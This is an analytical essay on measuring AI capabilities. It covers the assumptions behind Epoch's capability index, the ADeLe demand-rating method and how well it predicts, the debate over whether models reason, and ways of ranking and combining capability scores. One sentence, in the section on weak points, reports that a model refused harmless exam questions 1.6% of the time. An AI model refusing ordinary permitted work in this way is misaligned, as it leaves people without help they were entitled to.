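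The objection seems right, and Epoch shouldn't call the scale linear without saying that linearity is an assumption. How much this matters depends on how people use the index.

### Which uses need equal intervals?

Most everyday uses of the scale depend only on the order of the models, so the results would stay the same if we stretched one part of the scale and squeezed another. The order is enough to find the most capable model or the probability that Astra is better than Opus 5.5. It is also enough to work out how long a model led the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led for about a year and that no model since had led for even four months.

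Time lags can be measured without assuming that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Measuring this lag only requires finding when a closed model first reached the same level. Epoch also gives the gap as eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that comparison does assume that points are worth the same in both places.

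The scale doesn't need equal intervals to predict a score on a particular benchmark, because each benchmark's curve can be adjusted to offset any stretching of the scale. Equal intervals are also mostly unnecessary for measuring how much less computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. In one of their rougher checks, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that had about the same capability as earlier ones but used less computing power in training. The computing power needed fell by a median factor of about ten a year, though estimates ranged from two to 400.

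Claims about acceleration, however, depend on whether one unit represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score began to rise 1.9 times as fast in April 2024, close to the paper's factor of 1.95. The acceleration in the paper would disappear if one unit above the level of that month's best models represented half as much improvement as one unit below it, and benchmark scores alone can't rule this out.

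The essay's specific reason for suspicion is that the collection of tests may have tilted towards the strengths of reasoning models just as those models came out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are especially good at mathematics, coding and problems with several steps. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them test these skills. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

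The author rightly calls this far from conclusive, because the formula already allows for steeper slopes, so newer benchmarks could separate models more sharply without distorting the index. Epoch also points to a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Time horizons have a natural unit, the time a person needs, but the author suspects a similar distortion because METR also joined easier and harder sets of tasks.

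For questions about the pace of progress, the essay recommends quantities that people already care about, such as revenue, employment or the number of security incidents. These can't replace the index because they depend on many things besides capability. But a doubling of unemployment, unlike a rise from 150 to 174 on the ECI, is meaningful without any assumption about the shape of a curve.

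## Which capabilities predict success on an unfamiliar task?

An index such as Epoch's can estimate a model's score on a benchmark that other models have already taken. It can't predict whether the model will answer a single new question correctly, because item response theory requires earlier test-takers' answers to that question.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by rating the questions. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. A language model reads each question and rates its demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The models under test answer thousands of rated questions, and their results show what level of each demand they can handle. To predict how a model will do on a new question, a user only has to get that question rated.

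### The 18 scales

Eleven of the scales are cognitive. They refine part of an earlier taxonomy of 14 abilities.

| Scale | What a question can demand |
|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a stream of information |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding texts and ideas |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
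| Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps to solve the task from what doesn't |
| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering several lines of thought |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want and feel |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises |
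| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding where objects are and how they will interact |

Five more scales cover knowledge of the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, the formal sciences (such as mathematics and computing), the applied sciences (such as medicine and law), and everyday life.

The last two scales, called "extraneous", measure what makes a question harder without requiring better thinking. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. A model that gets 95% of single additions right would get all ten right in a set of ten only about 60% of the time, even though the set requires no better arithmetic. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it.

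The researchers also compute a 19th number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess will be wrong. For a question with four options, it is 75%.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to 5+, and its rubric describes every level and gives three example questions. The levels are supposed to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

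The researchers wrote the rubrics with this rule in mind but didn't test people to set the levels, and some of the ratings seem inconsistent with it. In one question, a celebrity is the subject of gossip that people will believe if she stays silent and that will spread further if she denies it. The reader has to choose which of four statements follows. Both the human raters and the language model rated this question level 5 for mind modelling, but one person in four would get it right by guessing.

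*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to base the levels on real human results. It starts from questions with known human success rates, uses a language model to help estimate what share of the world's population would answer them correctly, and converts that share into a level. Extrapolating from the people who took the test to everyone in the world could introduce errors.

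### Can a language model do the rating?

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. When their ratings for a question differed by two or more levels, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating.

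Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and about 0 when they are random. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86. So GPT-4o was about as close to the group as its members were to one another, though people who had not worked on the project might have agreed less.

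The disagreements can be large. GPT-4o gave the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 4 for knowledge of the applied sciences, while the human raters gave it a 0. Presumably GPT-4o classified the question as medicine and the raters classified it as biology, which is a natural science.

The ratings don't depend much on the order of the answer options. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options in 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92. The choice of rating model matters more. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus at 0.83, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed at 0.74.

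### Reading an ability from a success curve

Once the questions have ratings, a model's results on them give its level on each scale, which ADeLe's developers call an ability. Their main example is the natural science knowledge of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. They group questions by how much of this knowledge they require, plot the share that Llama got right at each level, and fit a falling logistic curve to the points. Llama's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3.

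Llama should get about half of the questions right at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

This curve uses only 3,785 of the 16,108 questions, because the researchers keep a question at a given level of natural science only if none of its other demands is higher. Suppose a question demands level 2 in natural science and level 5 in logical reasoning. If Llama gets it wrong, the logic is the more likely reason, so counting the failure would understate Llama's knowledge of science. Questions that demand only natural science would give a cleaner measure, but hardly any exist.

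Ties are allowed, so a question at level 4 for both science and logic counts towards both curves. If many questions are like this, weak logic can still lower a model's score for science. The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on how the demands are correlated across the questions, and that it works less well when few questions are pure.

The ability is more stable than an average score. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a factor score or the Epoch index.

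For the strongest models, however, the ability score is partly an assumption. Some scores are above 5, where the battery has no separate levels. The fit makes the curve fall by adding an imaginary point at level 20, with a success rate of zero and half of the total weight. This is reasonable for drawing a curve, but it makes an ability score of 7 an extrapolation.

The researchers also want level 4 to mean twice the demand of level 2, as four metres is twice two metres. They take this to mean that doubling the demand should halve the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. But that can't be true of a logistic curve. On a curve with an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4. If they did halve with each doubling, they would shrink towards zero without ever becoming negative, so success would never fall below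 50% and the model would have no ability level.

Like the Epoch index, ADeLe is more reliable for order than for distances. This is not a problem for its main predictor, which uses decision trees that depend only on the order of the levels.

### From a profile to a prediction

In the earlier toy example of a system with four abilities, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 would give these chances of success if each demand were the only one:

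| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

If the system has to meet all four demands, and meeting one doesn't affect its chance of meeting the others, we can multiply the four chances. The result is 7%, so the system will probably fail. Raising the second ability from 2 to 4 would lift the chance of success to 31%, while raising the third from 4 to 6 would lift it only to 8%, so the second ability explains the failure.

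Zhou and colleagues tried a different formula on real questions. It takes a kind of average of the separate chances:

S = ((p₁^r + p₂^r + … + pₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances for each demand, plus the chance of guessing correctly. When r is 1, S is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, S approaches the geometric mean, which gives more weight to the lowest chances. Setting r to 0.25 gave the best overall results.

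For the four chances in the toy example, without guessing, the formula gives 67% for r = 1, 57% for r = 0.25 and 52% for the geometric mean. None of these predicts failure, because three comfortable margins make up for one bad one. The formula can still be useful for ranking questions by likelihood of success, but its percentages aren't reliable.

### How accurate are the predictions?

To get better percentages, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Six were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, five were Llama models, and four were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. OpenAI's old Babbage-002 got the fewest questions right, at 10%, and its reasoning model o1 got the most, at 84%.

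The main predictor is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Its inputs are a question's 18 ratings and its unguessability. The researchers compared it with two predictors that worked from the question's text: another random forest, which used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings), and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

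The study measured the predictor's discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the probability that the predictor gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Calibration error is how far the predicted success rates are from the real ones. If the predictor says 70% for a group of questions and the model gets 65% of them right, the error for that group is five points.

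The researchers also tested the predictor at three degrees of unfamiliarity. In the easiest test, it had trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the second, they held out whole tasks, such as the physics questions in a benchmark whose chemistry questions may have been in the training data. In the third, they held out whole benchmarks.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
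|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.838 (1.1 points) | 0.811 (2.4) | 0.747 (3.8) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.692 (12.1) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.480 (11.4) |

Each cell gives discrimination, with the calibration error in brackets. The figures are averages that give more weight to the stronger models. (The competitors' results and the 1.1 points come from the preprint, and the rest come from the published version.)

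On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model distinguishes successes from failures as well as the ratings do, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor. The predictor that uses ratings took four seconds to train on a laptop chip once the questions had been rated. On new benchmarks, the ratings are clearly better. The word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing there, probably because their predictor had learned from the old benchmarks to associate success with topics and phrasings that went with failure in the new ones.

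The averages hide a large difference between models. In the preprint, discrimination for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, while for o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The battery has few questions that are too hard for o1, so o1's predictor had fewer failures to learn from. This is a problem for using the method on current models, which are much stronger.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the results as "~88% accuracy" on new tasks, but that figure seems to be GPT-4o's discrimination score on familiar tasks. Accuracy is a different measure, the share of questions on which the predictor correctly predicts success or failure. A predictor that always predicted success would be 84% accurate for o1 without distinguishing the questions o1 gets right from those it gets wrong.

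### Which demands carried the most weight?

To find out which ratings mattered, Zhou and colleagues shuffled one rating at a time among the questions and measured how much worse the predictor became. On average across the 15 models, the six most important inputs were, in order:

1. calibrating knowns and unknowns
2. unguessability
3. knowledge of the formal sciences
4. conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
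5. logical reasoning
6. identifying relevant information

Recognising the limits of one's knowledge ranks first. The input is a rating of how much a question demands this ability, not a measure of how well a model recognises its own limits. On questions where this demand dominates, success falls steeply as the rating rises, and the drop comes at about the same rating for most models. A high rating is therefore a good sign that a model may fail, whatever the reason.

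Mind modelling came last, with the two verbal scales and everyday knowledge just above it. Its rank is weak evidence of how important social skills are, because mind modelling is the dominant demand in only about 300 of the questions. Most of the benchmarks don't require it at all, so it had little chance to affect the predictions.

The ranking also varies with the family of models. Logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but outside the top ten for DeepSeek's. All four DeepSeek models had learned from a reasoning model, so perhaps logic was no longer why they failed. The researchers conclude that a short list chosen for one set of models or benchmarks is likely to be a poor choice for another.

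They then removed or merged some of the inputs and retrained the predictors. The last row of the table comes from a much simpler test, in which they asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Merged into 11 broader inputs | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
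| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only those three | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

Using 19 inputs instead of six improves predictions on familiar tasks, but is only slightly better on new benchmarks. The researchers chose the six using the whole battery, including the benchmarks they later held out, which slightly favours the short list. But when they added inputs in order of importance, predictions for unfamiliar questions stopped improving after about eight.

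Three of the inputs have nothing to do with thinking or knowledge: how long a question is, how unusual it is and how hard it is to answer by guessing. These three predict a good deal about success by themselves. The researchers see this as a fault in the benchmarks, because success should not depend on such features. Removing the three inputs makes the predictions only slightly worse, though, so the other ratings must contain much of the same information.

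The most awkward result for ADeLe is how well a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o predicts success. The researchers say that their scales beat this rating by a large margin, which is true on familiar tasks and new tasks. But on new benchmarks, which matter most for predicting success in unfamiliar conditions, the scales score 0.747 and the rating scores 0.699. Guessing scores 0.5, so asking GPT-4o one crude question gives about four-fifths of the scales' improvement over guessing. Adding a set of six categories of AI use to the difficulty rating raises its score to 0.711.

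Having 18 scales is still useful, but more for explaining a model's performance than for predicting it. A hospital can't tell from a single difficulty rating of 4 whether a model is likely to fail because it lacks medical knowledge or because it can't do the arithmetic, and the remedies are different.

### Can AI models reason?

The best example of such an explanation concerns the long-running dispute over whether language models can reason, in which papers on both sides cite test scores. Zhou and colleagues rated the questions in many of these tests and found that the word "reasoning" covered very different things.

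GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, requires little reasoning. A near-perfect score shows that a model can do simple arithmetic in several steps. GPQA, which people often cite as a test of reasoning, is hard mainly because it requires expert knowledge. Its harder version, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge but slightly less reasoning. The six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad are at level 4 or 5 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and most models did badly on them.

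The same model can therefore do well on one set of problems and badly on another. On OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. The easy problems are mostly at level 3 for reasoning, and more of the hard ones are at level 4. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's ability being close to these levels, where its chance of success falls fastest as demands rise.

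This is plausible, but the curve would have to be very steep. With a slope of 1, success would fall from 61.8% to 13.3% only if demand rose by 2.4 levels, but the average rise in any one reasoning demand is less than one level. Several demands rise together, including abstraction and the three kinds of critical thinking, and their effects may add up.

The researchers apply the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely shared 2025 paper in which Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell sharply with more, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence that models don't really reason. According to the ratings, extra discs mostly add volume, while the demand for reasoning stays moderate.

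The arithmetic supports them. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time. A critic could reply that staying accurate over a thousand steps is part of reasoning, and that calling it "extraneous" assumes the conclusion. Either way, someone who wants to use the model for long tasks needs to know about this limitation. But the collapse doesn't show that the model can't work out the next move.

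Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) sums up the finding as "AI can reason – but only to a point". This seems better than a simple yes or no on whether AI can reason, though the limit has moved since the study. OpenAI's o1 was the strongest of the 15 models in the study, while GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath's top tier.

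The ability profiles of the 15 models suggest that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and quantities, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and answering questions about other people's minds. The last result is tentative because there were few such questions.

### How unfamiliar were the new tasks?

Even the held-out benchmarks in these experiments were sets of written questions with answers that a computer could check. All 20 benchmarks used similar material, drawn from exams, science problems and puzzles. About a third of the questions (5,431) come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 academic subjects, based on the subject counts on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

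*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, mentions that models good at advanced mathematics may struggle to play Pokémon. ADeLe is meant to explain such differences, but its current version can't explain much about this one. The game takes thousands of actions, each of which changes what the player sees next, while the ADeLe battery has no pictures, hardly any questions that call for interaction, and no scale for navigation. Predicting how well an agent will do a week of office work would require new scales and new tests of whether those scales predict performance.

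Correlated demands are another reason for caution. In this battery, questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logic and critical thinking too, and two of the correlations are above 0.8. A predictor trained on such questions can't easily learn what happens when a task needs one of these without the others, as an unfamiliar task might. The researchers want future versions to include more questions with a single strong demand. They have also removed most of the questions with nearly identical ratings, and the remaining battery of 6,179 gives similar ability profiles.

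GPT-4o's ratings don't seem to merely reflect what is hard for GPT-4o. It was the most predictable of the 15 models under its own ratings, but also under DeepSeek-V3's, with a discrimination score of 0.876 on familiar tasks. Across all models, DeepSeek's ratings worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, scoring 0.835, 0.809 and 0.739 in the three tests. The small Llama's ratings were worse, at 0.803, 0.764 and 0.714, so the method needs a competent rater, but it doesn't have to be GPT-4o.

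Raters will have more trouble with harder questions. A model may correctly identify two research problems as far beyond its abilities but be unable to rank them by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set, from 5 to 10+, for questions rated at the top level of the first. The old ratings would remain valid, but someone would have to write rubrics for levels of difficulty that very few people can judge.

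They also invite others to add scales for propensities and safety. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have since addressed propensities with their formula, which has both an upper and a lower limit.

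## What makes one capability more important than another?

A developer can't work on 10 or 18 capabilities at once, so people who use these lists want to know which entries matter most. Importance depends on the purpose, so a researcher comparing models, a company deciding what to improve and a regulator worried about misuse need different ways to measure it.

### Five measures of importance

- **Share of variance:** how much of the variation in models' scores comes from differences in this capability.
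- **Loss of predictive accuracy:** how much worse someone predicts a system's successes and failures without information about this capability.
- **Gain in performance:** how much the average score rises when this capability improves by a stated amount and the others stay the same.
- **Tasks unlocked:** how many tasks the system can do reliably enough to be useful after the improvement but not before.
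- **Contribution to expected harm:** how much the improvement adds to expected harm, which is the number of harmful attempts times the chance that one succeeds times the damage it does.

Suppose a company has 100 office tasks for an AI assistant. All of them require reading, 15 also require coding, and another 25 also require remembering earlier work. The assistant reads correctly 80% of the time, codes correctly 50% of the time, and remembers correctly 50% of the time. If these chances are independent, it completes an average of 64 tasks, made up of 80% of the 60 that require only reading and 40% of the other 40.

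To measure variance, we need to compare the assistant with others, so suppose it has four rivals that read equally well. Their coding is right either 10% or 90% of the time and their memory either 40% or 60%, with one rival for each combination. Coding then moves a rival's score 4.8 points above or below the average of 64, and memory moves it two points. The variance is the sum of the squares of these numbers, about 23 and 4, so coding accounts for 85% of it.

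To measure predictive accuracy, suppose a manager guesses whether the assistant will complete each task. A manager who knows what every task requires will predict success on the 60 reading tasks and failure on the rest, and be right 72% of the time. A manager who can't tell which tasks require memory will also predict success on the memory tasks, and be right 67% of the time.

For the last three measures, suppose the developer raises one capability to 100%. The company uses the assistant only for tasks that it completes at least 75% of the time. Once a year, criminals use the assistant to try to break into a company's computers. This requires reading and coding, and does $10 million of damage if it succeeds.

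| Measure | Reading | Coding | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| Loss of predictive accuracy | 0 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Gain in average performance | 16 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| Tasks unlocked | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Added expected harm per year | $1 million | $4 million | $0 |

Each capability ranks first on at least one measure. Perfect reading would help with every task but would not bring any more tasks above 75%, because the 60 easy tasks are already above that level and the other 40 would only reach 50%.

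The size of the improvement matters too. If each capability rose by only ten percentage points, reading would still bring the largest gain in performance, but none of the three would unlock any tasks. A developer with a fixed budget would also need to consider the cost of each improvement, which none of these measures includes.

### What if every model has a capability, or none does?

Reading explains none of the variance in the example because all five assistants read equally well. Yet an assistant that couldn't read would fail all 100 tasks.

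A capability that every model lacks also doesn't contribute to the differences between their scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so it accounted for none of the 30-point gap between their AGI scores, although Hendrycks and colleagues consider it a major obstacle to AGI.

Predictive accuracy can identify some important capabilities that variance misses. If the assistants all scored 50% on memory, memory would explain none of the variance between them, but a manager who didn't know which tasks required it would still lose five points of accuracy. Predictive accuracy also reflects differences between tasks. It misses reading only because every task requires reading equally.

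*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in job descriptions. Employers look for skills that distinguish one candidate from another, so job descriptions leave out basic abilities, which employers can assume any adult has but can't assume an AI has.

Capabilities that every task requires are also hard to measure. Prunty and colleagues used 19,535 test questions, all of which required language, 97% of them at the two lowest levels above zero. They simulated 20 AI systems with known capabilities and tried to estimate those capabilities from the systems' results. When they assumed that strengths fully make up for weaknesses, their estimates for the three most widely required capabilities had correlations of 0.61 to 0.73 with the true values, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the other five.

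### How do correlated capabilities share importance?

Suppose planning and reasoning correlate at 0.95 across models, and each correlates at 0.8 with success at office work. Either alone accounts for 64% of the variance in success, and both together account for 65.6%.

An analyst who leaves out either planning or reasoning loses only 1.6 points, because the two carry nearly the same information. Each therefore looks unimportant, but leaving out both loses all 65.6 points.

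The analyst could instead add reasoning and planning one at a time. Whichever is added first gets credit for 64 points, and the other gets 1.6. The Shapley value averages the credit over both orders, which gives each capability 32.8 points. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it is still a convention. If someone splits reasoning into two nearly identical entries, planning's share will fall from a half to about a third, although nothing about planning has changed.

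ADeLe's ranking of demands may have this problem, because it came from shuffling one rating at a time and some of the ratings are highly correlated.

One remedy is to merge such capabilities. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 and dropped two because GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, which rated the questions, disagreed on how much each question required them. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, using a correlation of about 0.5 as the cut-off. A higher cut-off would have left more groups. The researchers point out that two capabilities in a group may be quite different things that the same questions happen to require.

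Merging capabilities into one group avoids dividing credit between them arbitrarily, but it can't show which of them is responsible for success. Researchers need tasks that require one capability without the others, or an experiment that improves only one, to find that out.

### Combining a profile into one score

A ranking of whole systems also depends on the rule for combining their capability scores. The most common rules come from the formula that Zhou and colleagues used to average a system's chances of success, with scores in place of chances. The exponent, p, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1, the geometric mean when p is 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

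| Scores in ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 10% |
| All ten at 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The system with one domain at 10% beats the even one on the first two rules and loses on the last two.

Under an ordinary average, a point gained in any domain makes up for a point lost in another. Under the geometric mean, equal proportional gains count equally, so going from 10% to 20% in a weak domain counts as much as going from 45% to 90% in a stronger one. The harmonic mean penalises weak domains more heavily still. Under the minimum, the overall score is that of the weakest domain, so improving any other domain does not raise it.

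Whether strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another depends on the task. Prunty and colleagues suggest that someone who forgets to do things they had planned might compensate with structured planning. But a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive a car without learning the actions involved.

If a job consists of ten equally common kinds of task, and each requires a different domain, a system with nine domains at 90% and one at 0% will complete 81% of the work, which is exactly the ordinary average of its scores. If every task requires all ten domains and the chances of success in each are independent, those chances must be multiplied. A system with 70% in every domain would then complete only 2.8% of the tasks, even though it scores 70% under every averaging rule.

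In Prunty and colleagues' simulation, capabilities were slightly easier to estimate from these questions under rules that give more weight to weak capabilities. The average correlation between estimated and true capabilities rose from 0.79 with full compensation to 0.84 with a rule closer to the minimum. But in each case the researchers generated the simulated results with the same rule they used to analyse them. As they acknowledge, the improvement doesn't show that real tasks follow the rule closer to the minimum.

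### Is GPT-5's score 58%, 24% or 0%?

Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, for example, depends heavily on how capabilities are weighted and combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that whoever chooses the weights and the combining rule for such a score should disclose them.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the ten abilities but changes how their scores are combined. It proposes taking the generalized mean of the scores at every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averaging the results.

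| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over the rules | 7% | 24% |

(Hendrycks and colleagues' own total for GPT-5 was 57%.)

The 16% is an artefact of the tiny positive number that Fourati substituted for zeros to keep the formula from breaking down. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean would otherwise be zero. If we substitute 1% instead, the geometric mean is about 39%. The 24% has the same problem, since it averages over rules that use the substitution.

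Fourati supports the 24% by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, both closer to 24% than to 58%. But the same paper lists a score of 88.1% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5.1, a later version, so a different choice of benchmark would have supported a much higher number.

Results under strict rules also depend heavily on how finely someone divides the list, because a finer list gives a system more chances to score zero, and a single zero can greatly lower the total. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and none in the fifth, culture. The ordinary average of the five is 80%, but Fourati's geometric mean is 6.3%, which implausibly suggests that GPT-4 had almost no general knowledge.

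*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines capability scores into an index using a weighted geometric mean, and suggests judging each capability's importance by how much the index rises when that capability improves slightly. With equal weights, the same small improvement raises the index nine times as much for a capability at 10% as for one at 90%. But if two capabilities are at zero, improving either one alone leaves the index at zero, so neither appears to matter even though the system needs both.

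It seems better to keep the whole profile of scores and choose a rule for combining them once the task is known. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that a total can hide differences that a later decision depends on. A total of 81% could mean 81% in every domain, or a complete failure in one of them. Even if the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose are reported separately, someone still has to choose how to combine the results of many tasks within each faculty.

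### How much do weak points matter in practice?

Humanity's First Exam, a set of elementary questions by Kelly and colleagues, measures how well models do when they have to succeed every time. The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when all 16 answers to a set of four variants had to be right. This stricter measure is like using the minimum, since one wrong answer fails the whole set.

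If mistakes were spread evenly across the questions, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual results are better because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

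A small gap between two models on a single try can become a large one when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Opus refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. This lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points, which reflect a propensity rather than a capability.

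Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon, the second judge, classified 72% of the wrong answers as perception errors.

Measured by the number of errors, perception is therefore the most important weakness on this exam. The figure doesn't carry over to everyday use, because the exam is heavy on images and on questions that models had failed. Better vision wouldn't help someone who only sends text. But Su and colleagues also found this weakness with their own exam.

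The exam also shows that the same improvement can help much more with some tasks than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Longer reasoning can correct calculation errors, but it seems to help little when the model has misread an image.

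Two other models show that the choice of combining rule can change a real ranking. These are again scores for getting all 16 answers right:

| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| Space and position | 62.4% | 56.8% |
| Vision | 47.9% | 55.7% |
| Average of the four | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Geometric mean | 69.5% | 67.8% |
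| Minimum | 47.9% | 55.7% |

Gemini leads on the average and the geometric mean, and Claude leads on the minimum. The margins of error for vision overlap substantially, so the two models may be closer than they look.

### Do published inventories rank their entries?

Few taxonomies rank capabilities by a stated measure. Hendrycks and colleagues give every broad ability the same weight, and Burnell and colleagues don't weight their faculties. One ranking orders ADeLe's demands by how much predictive accuracy falls without each one, but the order differs between model families. Rankings by harm rest mostly on expert judgement.

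Prunty and colleagues produced the most explicit ranking by surveying 410 workers in six fields, from warehousing to programming. Each worker chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by picking five of the 18 capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. Capabilities they didn't pick got zero.

Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to carry out a learned routine) got the most points for nearly every activity. Activities differed mainly in which capabilities ranked next. For example, social skills got more points for work with other people, and mental simulation got more for creative work.

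These points measure what workers believe their tasks require, which is different from all five measures above. The method may also undervalue abilities that people take for granted. For example, workers may not think to assign points to understanding that objects still exist when out of sight, because few have met a colleague who lacks this ability. It was the weakest capability on average in the researchers' tests of six AI systems.

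The ranking seems fairly stable at the top. Workers recruited through companies and those recruited online gave similar weights to the capabilities within each activity, with an average correlation of 0.80. The two groups agreed less about which activities most require a given capability (0.52), mainly because few people picked the less popular capabilities. New AI models shouldn't change these weights much, because the weights describe what the work requires.

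Rankings based on models' scores are less stable. In Zhu's analysis of 12 benchmarks, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, and to 94.5% with rank-based correlations.

A factor that explained a large share of variance didn't necessarily predict well either. Zhu's first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variance in held-out economic benchmark scores, compared with 77% for a plain average. This may be partly because Zhu's method split general ability across three correlated factors, so the first captured only part of it.

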